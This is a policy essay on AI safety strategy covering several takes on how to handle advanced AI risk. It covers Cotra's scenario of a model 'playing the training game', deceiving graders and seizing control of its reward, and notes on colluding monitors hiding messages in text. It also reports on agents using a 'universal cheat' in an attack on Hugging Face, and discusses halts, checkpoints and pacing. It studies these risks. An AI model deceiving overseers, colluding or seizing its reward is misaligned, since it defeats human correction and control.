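Yudkowsky and Soares want to hold AI back for decades, until smarter people can take over the research. Other writers agree with them about most of the danger but think today's researchers can deal with it, provided they learn enough from each new system or get enough help from AI. Several of them also want limits on development.

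### Two warnings from 2022

In July 2022, a month after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, described in detail how ordinary training could lead to an AI takeover. Her *Without specific countermeasures* is about an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do science.

In Cotra's scenario, people grade the work of Alex, an AI model trained by a company called Magma, and they make mistakes. Alex can therefore earn more reward by sometimes telling the graders what they want to hear than by always being honest, and if it understands its own situation, training will push it to do so. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Once Alex has passed its safety tests, Magma puts hundreds of thousands of copies to work on chips, software and AI itself. Research speeds up so much that Magma's staff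 can no longer judge individual decisions, so they grade the copies on crude signs such as rising profits. Eventually the copies could get more reward by seizing control of the grading than by pleasing the graders. If Magma caught an early attempt and penalised it, Alex might only learn to wait for a better opportunity.

Cotra thought an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead without stopping, if one particular training method could produce AI able to transform science, and if companies took only basic precautions. She did not claim that companies would be so reckless. She was asking what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover, and she said she was not arguing that one is inherently very hard to avoid. Because her argument is about one training method, it gives researchers a reason to look for a better one.

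She ends with questions she wants AI companies to start asking. They include which training methods the argument doesn't apply to, whether those methods are practical, and which tests should reassure anyone if the model may be trying to game them. She says the most important question may be how people would know it was time to halt or slow AI development, and how they would do it. So she treats a halt as something to prepare for while the research goes on.

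She also gave reasons to doubt that anyone would stop in time. She expected somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race ahead and everyone else to feel pressure to keep up. She thought the evidence could stay ambiguous, because if researchers find less and less misbehaviour, the model may have improved or may have learned what the tests look for. By the time the evidence was beyond dispute, a takeover attempt might be only months away. This is a serious problem for any plan to study AI until it looks dangerous and then stop, and better tests would only partly solve it.

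Later that year, Ngo and colleagues surveyed research that might help. Researchers could train models to criticise other models' answers, search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train on them, or look for misaligned goals inside a network before releasing it. Ngo and colleagues saw no consensus on whether these methods would keep working on AI well beyond human ability. But because the field had been so small, they expected that many fruitful lines of research had yet to be found. Yudkowsky doubted that more money would help, and adding researchers would be one way to test which view was right.

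Ngo and colleagues conclude that the stakes are too high to justify "disregarding or postponing the work". Their survey also covers research on how laboratories and countries could agree not to sacrifice safety in a race. One line of that research would let developers prove facts about a training run without revealing their code or data. Inspectors enforcing a halt would also find these methods useful.

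Four years later, Cotra helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face in a joint inquiry by METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and the safety laboratory Redwood Research. The investigators found that the agents had developed what they called a universal cheat. This is fairly close to the behaviour she described in 2022, although these agents did not stay hidden.

### Testing one step at a time

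Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They define AGI as a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that someone will build one by 2030, see no reason why progress should stop at human level, and think AI research done by AI could set off a runaway acceleration. Someone else might call for a halt based on the same premises.

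Shah and colleagues rely on the premise that general abilities will not suddenly jump if developers increase computing power and research effort fairly gradually. They call this approximate continuity. Abilities could still grow as much in a month as they now do in a year if the inputs did. But developers would pass through the intermediate stages, and at each one they could test their methods and find out which assumptions had failed. Shah and colleagues accept that a single leap from today's chatbots to AI that made all human work obsolete would very likely bring some major problem they had not foreseen.

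Developing AI in small steps is a reply to the argument about a first critical try, since the last untested step is then small as well. But small steps don't guarantee enough time for testing at each stage. Suppose ten stages separate current systems from dangerous ones, and each takes six months to test properly. Testing then takes five years. If AI agents shorten the gap between stages to one month, developers must skip most of the testing or agree to wait.

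For most risks, Shah and colleagues would release a technology in stages and fix what goes wrong. For harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, they rule this out and call for work in advance. As a precedent, they cite the Manhattan Project, whose physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Alignment researchers have no theory good enough to settle their questions by calculation, as those physicists did, so Shah and colleagues' plan depends much more on experiments.

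The DeepMind researchers choose methods that a company could quickly add to its current training process, because AGI may come soon. They leave slower theoretical work, such as agent foundations, out of their main plan, though they think it deserves investment. The plan has two lines of defence.

- Training an aligned model. Two copies might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, so that if one hides a subtle error the other exposes it. Developers would also search for situations in which the model behaves badly and train it on those.
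- Limiting the damage if that fails. The company would treat the model as an employee it cannot trust, restricting its access and monitoring what it does.

Shah and colleagues describe all this as a roadmap with many open problems. They say that interpretability cannot yet catch a model that merely appears aligned, and that they are far from certifying a model as safe by understanding how it works. They could argue instead that 2025 models were too weak to cause severe harm even if they tried, but they warned that this argument might soon stop applying. The attack on Hugging Face fell well short of severe harm in their sense, but it made the argument harder to use.

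The plan also doesn't cover the systems MIRI fears most. It addresses abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later work. That is reasonable if researchers, helped by AI, can prepare for each new generation of systems. If they can't, the company's systems may improve beyond what its safety plan covers.

### How AI could outrun the problem

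In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher. Shah and colleagues disagree with making that the main aim and see automation as a way to speed up alignment research. The difference is small in the long run, because they also expect AI to do "the vast majority" of the thinking that safety requires.

In *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects people to succeed in building superintelligent agents, perhaps very soon, and thinks that humans would be "sidelined, or dead" if such agents escaped control. He counts coping with competition and with less careful developers as part of solving the problem. Unlike the DeepMind plan, his series addresses full-blown superintelligence from the start. In *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), he describes the role of AI labour as "a tale of two feedback loops", and the next month he gave a talk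 at Anthropic on automating alignment research.

Automation could work like this:

1. A developer trains a model that can do useful alignment research but could not overpower people.
2. The developer runs thousands of copies, which work much faster than people and do not need years of education.
3. Human researchers, helped by other models, check the results and keep the ones that hold up.
4. They use those results to train and test a slightly stronger model, which does better research, and repeat the process.

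AI that can do alignment research can usually do other AI research too, so the feedback loop that speeds up alignment research runs alongside one that makes systems more capable. Alignment research has to stay ahead. Yudkowsky guessed that the safety problem needs thirty years, and the median estimate in MIRI's 2023 poll was nine years to AGI. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment takes three years and AGI arrives in about eleven months. For both to finish together, AI would have to speed up alignment research more than three times as much as it speeds up the rest.

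AI-assisted alignment research could get ahead of capability research if developers gave safety most of their AI labour, or if capability research had to wait for chips and long training runs. But alignment researchers need chips too, and competition encourages companies to use their agents on the next product. OpenAI's figures on how much work its agents do cover its research staff in general, so they don't show which kind of research is ahead. A developer could also stop training stronger models for a while and use the existing ones for alignment research, which is close to Scott Alexander's surgical pause.

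How strong either loop would be is also unclear. Shah and colleagues borrow the terms "Foom" and "Fizzle" for two possibilities. In a Foom, a proportional improvement in AI software leads to a more than proportional increase in research, so progress accelerates. In a Fizzle, the increase is less than proportional and progress slows. They consider Foom plausible, but they cite economists who do not expect it, including Daron Acemoglu, who forecast that AI would add no more than 0.9% to US economic output in ten years. A Fizzle would give people more time but less help from AI. The case for relying on automation is weakest if AI research accelerates itself but alignment research does not.

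### Trusting the AI that does the work

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment could also deceive people about the solution. This objection applies even if the AI has no plan to take over. If people reward a model for convincing research, it may, like Alex, learn to convince them with bad research. People are probably least able to recognize bad research when it is about systems beyond human ability.

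Having one AI check another helps only if the checker is reliable. Ngo and colleagues expect human-level systems to be capable of some forms of collusion, especially if they work too fast for people to follow or hide messages in ordinary text. Shah and colleagues say that monitors may also be misaligned and fail to report what they see. Copies of the same model are particularly poor checks on each other, because a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them.

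So the plan seems circular. People need trustworthy AI to do the research that will make AI trustworthy.

People do not have to trust an AI that does alignment research when they can check its results, and some alignment results can be checked. Suppose an AI proposes a method for finding hidden goals. Human researchers can train some models to have hidden goals, keep the list secret, and see whether the method finds them. Shah and colleagues want teams to build deliberately flawed models partly for such studies. A good score would be evidence that the method works, and a dishonest AI could not easily fake it, but the method might still miss goals that arise by accident in a much stronger model.

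Developers could also begin with systems too weak to deceive anyone reliably and use each generation to help supervise the next. Cotra called help from models almost as intelligent as Alex potentially the most important exception to her argument. But she doubted that it would be easy to turn this into a working strategy, and she did not know how long it would be before models became too capable to control. The useful stage may be short, because a model that understands AI training well enough to improve it probably also understands a good deal about its own training.

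I expect automation to help most with experiments whose answers people can check, and least with deciding whether a method will still work on a system that could take control. Advocates of a halt care mainly about that decision. Many automated experiments might reduce the uncertainty, but somebody still has to judge when the evidence is good enough.

### An AI that explains and does not act

Yoshua Bengio, who also led the 2026 international report, has proposed a way to avoid relying on an automated researcher with goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the danger comes from combining great ability with agency, the capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world. They want developers to build a "Scientist AI" that understands the world but doesn't pursue goals in it.

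The Scientist AI would have two parts. One would generate theories that explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Current language models are trained largely to imitate what people write and to produce answers people approve of. The Scientist AI would instead treat that writing as evidence to explain. Given a false claim on a website, it would estimate the probability that the claim is true and infer why someone might have made it.

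Bengio and colleagues see three uses for their proposed Scientist AI: speeding up science, blocking dangerous actions by other AI systems, and helping people research superintelligence more safely. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm in that situation, and block the action if the probability exceeded a limit people had set. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that does a lot. If an agent took a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, people should expect about one harmful action a day. The guardrail would also have to estimate tiny probabilities accurately, and an agent searching for a plan that passes might find one whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

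The approach is mathematically attractive because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution, whereas Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. The guarantee holds only in the limit, and any real system will be an approximation. More computing power also can't make up for missing data, though the system should then report that it is uncertain.

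Bengio and colleagues spend much of the paper on how the Scientist AI, which is designed not to be an agent, might become one. A prediction can change what it predicts, for instance if a published forecast affects an election. The researchers would therefore ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. People could also turn it into an agent on purpose, by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal, carrying it out and reporting what happened. Bengio and colleagues say that preventing this will take laws and security as well as technical safeguards.

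MIRI believes that removing an AI's goals would also remove most of its ability to solve long problems. With the Scientist AI, people choose the goal and carry out the steps, while the system estimates which experiments would be most informative. This may be enough for a lot of science, but it would probably be slower than an agent that runs the whole project, and competitors could build that agent. Conjecture faced the same problem with cognitive emulation.

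### Research together with restrictions

Bengio and colleagues write that people must either choose not to build superintelligent agents or find a way to make them safe by design before building them. They do not expect a better design to win the competition between companies and countries by itself, and they see global coordination as the only way out of it. They hope coordination will be easier to agree on if a safer kind of AI can supply many of the benefits, so research would support a restriction by reducing what people give up.

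Shah and colleagues write about technical work from inside a company building frontier AI, yet they call governance "equally if not more important." One careful developer achieves little if another ignores the precautions. Research also matters to people who want a ban. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety, and scientists need research to reach that consensus.

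Whether developers could still work on Scientist AI depends on how a restriction is worded. The compute limit in the MIRI team's sample treaty applies whether or not a system is an agent, so it would stop developers from training a large Scientist AI. A ban covering only superintelligent agents would allow that training. The 2025 Statement would leave a modest Scientist AI legal but could cover one vastly more capable than people, even if it never acted.

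The DeepMind plan conflicts more directly with a halt, since it relies on testing alignment methods on each new generation of models. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that existing models already show enough unexplained behaviour to study for decades. Researchers could settle part of this dispute by saying which alignment questions they can't study on existing models. If they need stronger models only as better research assistants, the reason for building them weakens as the assistants improve.

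## The case for slowing at set thresholds

Some people want developers to keep building more capable systems but to slow down or stop when tests show danger, until safeguards catch up. In 2023 a few companies promised to do this voluntarily. By the end of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted limits that would apply to their competitors as well.

### The companies' own promises

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy (RSP) and promised to pause if its models' abilities outpaced the safeguards the policy required. Evan Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, defended such policies a month later in the post *RSPs are pauses done right*. He thought an immediate pause would be hard to sustain because its advocates had not specified what would end it. Under a scaling policy, tests of a model's abilities show when to stop and tests of its safety show when to resume. He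 also hoped governments would later turn the policies into law.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy whose wife was president of Anthropic, was gloomier. In *We're Not Ready*, also from October 2023, he wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. Since it wasn't, he backed scaling policies as a compromise. People who thought the danger was remote could agree to stop if it appeared, because they didn't expect to have to.

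Many advocates of a pause feared that this compromise would replace an actual pause. If a legislator proposed making companies stop now, a company could point to its promise to stop later. The early policies also contained little detail about the most dangerous levels of ability, which the companies planned to define as they approached them.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended the vagueness. He thought it could take decades of research to make AI risk management as mature as it is in other industries. Meanwhile, companies could treat their commitments like new products, releasing a rough version, noticing what goes wrong and improving it. He suggested that critics worry less about the lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise the policies and whether they resolve the questions they list as open.

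This defence assumes that revisions improve the policies, but a revision can also remove a commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Hubinger's argument for tying a pause to tests still holds, but the argument for letting companies enforce it on themselves is much weaker. Every leading company has close competitors, so any of them could give the same reason for not pausing.

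One solution is for competing developers to pause together. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, describes a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. The versions range from a voluntary pause that relies on public pressure to one required by law.

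### AI that helps build its successor

In June 2026, four months after weakening its own pledge, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development or pause it for a while. Its main concern was recursive self-improvement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, Amodei wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

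People still direct AI development, but in full recursive self-improvement they would not. Even someone who expects alignment research to succeed has a reason to slow down because of that prospect, since examining a new model takes time. If the model starts building its successor before researchers finish examining it, a hidden flaw could affect the successor's training, and they would then have two models to investigate.

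In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, that competition discouraged each company from slowing down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made the statement easier to sign.

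The signatories expressed a range of views in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no company or country was willing to leave alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

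On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that companies had to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

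Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine" for alignment research. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

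This argument is good for laboratory research but weaker for the other purposes a pause might have served. Governments could have spent 2023 working out how to inspect data centres or license developers, which did not require powerful models. The July signatories, including Amodei, complained that such tools still did not exist. The gold mine also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that researchers can do without stronger models.

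### One checkpoint from trigger to release

Amodei's plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside every company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. On 30 November Amodei added five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out. NDTV Profit describes the checkpoint he had suggested in September. Put together, they would take a new model through roughly these stages:

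1. Assessment. The company assesses the risks before it starts training the model, and again before its own staff start using it. Checks only before public release would come too late for a model that does harm inside the company.
2. Trigger. Tests show that the model has reached an ability defined in advance. This might be breaking into well-defended networks without help.
3. Stop. The company may not develop the model further or release it until it has evidence of particular safety properties. For a model that can break into networks, it might have to show that the model leaves alone any target outside its task, that monitors would notice if it didn't, and that thieves could not steal its weights.
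4. Check. A government agency or a licensed auditor tests the model. Evaluators who work inside the company, with access much like an employee's, check whether it really follows the practices it claims to follow.
5. Decision. If the evidence is good enough, the company proceeds. If the model poses an unacceptable risk or falls short of the standard, the authorities can block its training, internal use or release.
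6. Wait. After a large gain in ability, the company waits 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve the next generation, and the regulator can extend the wait. A company that finished a model on 1 March could start using it this way on 30 April at the earliest, or on 30 May under the longer period.

A 90-day wait before a new model can help build its successor would matter most when progress is fast. If a company finished a new model every four months, each model could help for only about a month, compared with nine months if the company took a year per model. The rule would therefore be a small burden if recursive self-improvement turns out to be slow. But it covers only large gains, so a company might try to avoid the wait by splitting a large gain into several small ones.

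Anthropic has begun a weaker version on its own. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while small-scale research continued. Mynavi News reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

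Many details remain open, especially the level of ability that triggers a checkpoint. Amodei also considered limits on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI, but he thought companies could get round these more easily than tests of a model's behaviour. But a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

### How OpenAI would draw the line

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. They wanted developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. They also wanted a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and this limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

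The limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because Altman and Brockman think a system vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. So a developer could pass every safety test and still have to stop. This goes beyond Amodei's checkpoints and is close to a ban on superintelligence with an adjustable threshold. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

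OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester takes a passage, notes the probability *p* that the model gave to each word that came next, averages −ln *p* over the passage, and raises *e* to that average. Lower is better, since a model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, while one that gave each of them one in two has a perplexity of 2. Any developer can measure its own model this way before giving it tools or internet access.

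Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports several problems with the measure. Pachocki, who had introduced the idea a week earlier, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them with internal code. Altman and Brockman give no figure for humans, so nobody can yet say how far above people a given score is. A predictive score also doesn't show whether a model would attack anyone.

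They seem to accept some of this, since they would also use other evaluations and make monitorability the main criterion at the first threshold. A model is monitorable if people can tell what it is doing and why. Pachocki's doubts about reading models' reasoning steps explain why OpenAI would start there. If people could no longer monitor models, much of the evidence at later checkpoints would be less useful.

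Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on shared standards. Diario TI notes that the two men give governments no specific role and don't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants legislation, but he expects laws to take time, so he also wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

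### Slowing without judging each model

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, responded to the July statement within about a week with *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper gives four options for the US government, most of which do not require a regulator to decide whether a particular model is dangerous.

The simplest way to slow down is a temporary pause, in which companies would use all their computing power to run existing models for customers and none to train new ones. They would still earn money, but they could use the time to prepare for a faster restart.

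A company could instead resume training with its computing power split into fixed shares, such as 70% for customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for making models more capable. A regulator would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so the company would have to publish the results and most of the code from its safety share. It would then gain little by hiding capability work there, since it would fund all of the work and its competitors would share the benefit. The group credits Hubinger with inspiring this idea. However, a company might keep its most advanced code out of the safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start the safety share at about 5% and raise it if the work proved worthwhile.

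An alternative to fixed shares is to let companies use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. That wait is at least three times as long as Amodei's. A company that produced a model every four months would have to use AI assistants at least two generations old. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that capabilities could build up without feedback from real use, and that it is hard to define when training ends. Developers can keep modifying a model after its main training run, so they and the regulator would argue about when the nine months began.

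The group would prefer a cap on risk, if governments could carry it out well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, which would have to stay below a limit. A company could go faster by being safer, for instance by choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor. The group assumes, for illustration, that the dangerous stretch lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover. It thinks careful regulation might cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, which would mean a risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies.

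If three companies each ran a 1% risk a month, their combined risk would be about 42% over 18 months, or about 60% if slowing down stretched the period to 30 months. The monthly limit would therefore have to fall as the slowdown lengthened. Even a 40% risk is enormous next to the American aviation standard the group cites, which allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

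The AI Futures Project thinks slowing is most valuable late, when smarter AI can help with the research and mistakes are more dangerous, though fixed computing shares gain most of their time early. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time companies would rather fire all their human programmers than do without AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all want to try moderate pacing. Waiting for the ideal moment is risky because people might not agree that it had arrived until a more dangerous one had passed.

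### Why critics don't trust it

Pacing may benefit the companies proposing it. Anthropic began selling shares to the public eleven days before Amodei published his second essay. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them. Strict testing rules could protect large companies from smaller ones that can't afford to comply.

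In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with many of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposals but notes that the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophe. Bullock wants someone to write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

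Amodei says he will make such legislation one of his top priorities. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for those two things. Bullock's test is still better evidence than an essay, because lobbying against a bill is cheap and hard for the public to see.

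Critics also ask why companies that think they should slow down don't do so. Amodei answers in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* that six weeks is very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI, which paused training of its most capable models in September, says it had no way to know whether others were following comparable standards. These answers explain why a company won't stop for long by itself, but not why it can't stop for a few months. Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown that short delays are possible.

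It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that products kept coming out on schedule. But Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

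Embedded evaluators should fix the problem of trust, but companies currently admit them voluntarily and can withdraw their access. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that laboratories are already giving evaluators less than full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post suggested copying banking law, which gives examiners a legal right of entry. That would prevent a company from removing evaluators when their findings could cost it money.

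The most serious objection is that no one may be able to judge the evidence at a checkpoint. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval might let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." The risk cap their own organisation prefers has the same weakness, and the organisation had warned that companies would pressure the assessors. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that Amodei's waits were too short and that nothing in his proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

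A regulator can enforce a fixed 90-day wait without understanding the model, as long as it can tell when training ended and what the model has been used for. The benefit of the wait depends on what researchers could learn in that time, and no test can yet confirm a capable system's goals. The case for checkpoints is therefore stronger for dangers that testers can observe, such as attacks on outside computers, than for the danger of a system that behaves well until it no longer needs to.

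### How this differs from a halt

The MIRI team's sample treaty would stop a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP based on its size alone. Under Amodei's principles, a company would assess the risks and could then begin training unless the authorities blocked it. If tests found a dangerous ability, the company would stop work on that model until it had shown its safeguards were good enough. Other companies could continue if their models had not reached the threshold.

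A halt usually blocks new frontier models until the general condition for lifting it is met. Checkpoints usually allow development until something triggers a stop, and each developer can end its own stop by producing evidence. If tests miss a dangerous ability, a checkpoint lets development continue, while a halt's compute limit still prevents the training run. But if the limit is unnecessary, it prevents a harmless model and whatever good that model would have done.

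Whether checkpoints amount to a halt depends on the standard of proof. If regulators demanded evidence that nobody could supply, every company that reached the threshold would have to stop until research produced that evidence. The AI Futures Project's first option is effectively a temporary halt. A weak standard might hardly slow anyone.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he thinks companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states but leave his other two reasons, and MIRI denies that companies can build AI safely.

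## The case that a pause would backfire

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Other critics think a pause could make an AI catastrophe more likely. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, the open-source group that Connor Leahy co-founded, made this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023).

She wrote it for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good with their time and money. Ben West, who organised the debate, explained in *Debate series* that an open letter that March had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce the risk. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Nobody argued for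 the letter's six-month pause as it stood, although many of them had signed it.

Belrose opposes a pause for two reasons. She doubts that governments could ever agree on a global one that did what its advocates want. Even if they agreed on one, she thinks the authority needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Most of her essay is about the kind of pause she considers realistic, which some Western countries would adopt and which would not restrict chip research.

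In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of uncontrollable AI, counts only the interests of people alive today, most of whom will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. In his models, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, and the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also lists ways a pause could do harm but doesn't estimate how likely they are. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead* (2026), calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

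The other is Anton Leicht, who used to work in German politics and AI policy. His *Press Play To Continue* responds to the bill to stop data centre construction that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March. He adds the political argument that campaigners for a well-designed pause will probably get a badly designed one.

### Researchers would lose their best test subjects

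Belrose notes that engineers almost never get a complex system right on the first try. They observe what it does, correct it and look again. A pause in 2023 would have left alignment researchers testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She did not consider GPT-4 poorly aligned just because users could trick it into saying harmful things, since people can also trick a well-meaning human assistant.

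Belrose bases her optimism on what she calls the white box argument. Nobody can see most of what happens in a child's brain, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Developers, by contrast, can read every weight in a neural network, and training adjusts all of them to improve whatever score the developers choose. Belrose concludes that little in a network can stay hidden from training. A secret plan to kill people would not improve the network's score, so training would almost certainly weaken the plan.

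This goes too far, because training responds to a plan only if the plan affects the score. A plan that stays dormant in every training example doesn't, so the only pressure against it is training's tendency to favour simple solutions, which Belrose does cite. One commenter on her essay added that training rewards planning and gathering knowledge, which might lead a very capable system to value power. Another suggested training a model to betray others in a simulated game, then seeing how much further training on other tasks it takes to remove the ability.

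Belrose also points to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study, so they worked on theory and toy experiments. She regards that period as a kind of pause and thinks most of its output, including MIRI's, was irrelevant or misleading. But the field was also tiny then, and a pause today would freeze AI at a level far beyond what researchers had at the time. That period is therefore weak evidence of what researchers would achieve during a pause now.

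How much alignment researchers would lose in a pause depends on when it happens. In 2023, a handful of them told Alexander that they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. If Amodei is right that researchers can learn far more from current models than from those of 2023, Belrose's objection to a pause, which was good then, is much weaker now. Some of the work may not need new models. In a podcast interview that Tom Reed summarises, the guest says that experiments on frontier models can only approach superintelligence "from below", and he wants to add theoretical research, which could continue through a pause.

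### Overhang

Belrose's second mechanism is overhang, the unused chips and methods that build up during a halt and that developers could use all at once when it ends, causing a sudden jump in capabilities. The amount of computing a dollar buys on a GPU doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a ten-year pause that did not restrict hardware progress would end with chips 16 times as cost-effective, and a twenty-year pause with chips 256 times as cost-effective.

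Training runs grow with budgets as well as with falling chip prices, so the backlog could build up much faster. Suppose the largest affordable training run grows 5 times a year, and better methods cut the computing needed for the same result to a third each year. If governments cap the size of training runs for three years while both trends continue, a developer could then afford a run 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as large as the last one before the pause, using methods 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as efficient. Matching that run with the old methods would take 3,375 times as much computing as the last run before the pause.

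Limits on chip production would change this a great deal, as the table shows for the same three years.

| What governments limit | Growth in the largest run | Growth in efficiency | Combined jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs only | 125 times | 27 times | 3,375 times |
| Run size, and chip output enough to cut growth to 2 times a year | 8 times | 27 times | 216 times |
| Run size, and all production of new AI chips | None | 27 times | 27 times |
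| All of that, and research on methods, so that efficiency grows 1.5 times a year | None | 3.4 times | 3.4 times |

The third row holds only if nobody gathers a larger share of the existing chips for one training run. Making only chips that can't train models would have a similar effect. Progress in methods is much harder to prevent, because researchers can work on them with small experiments.

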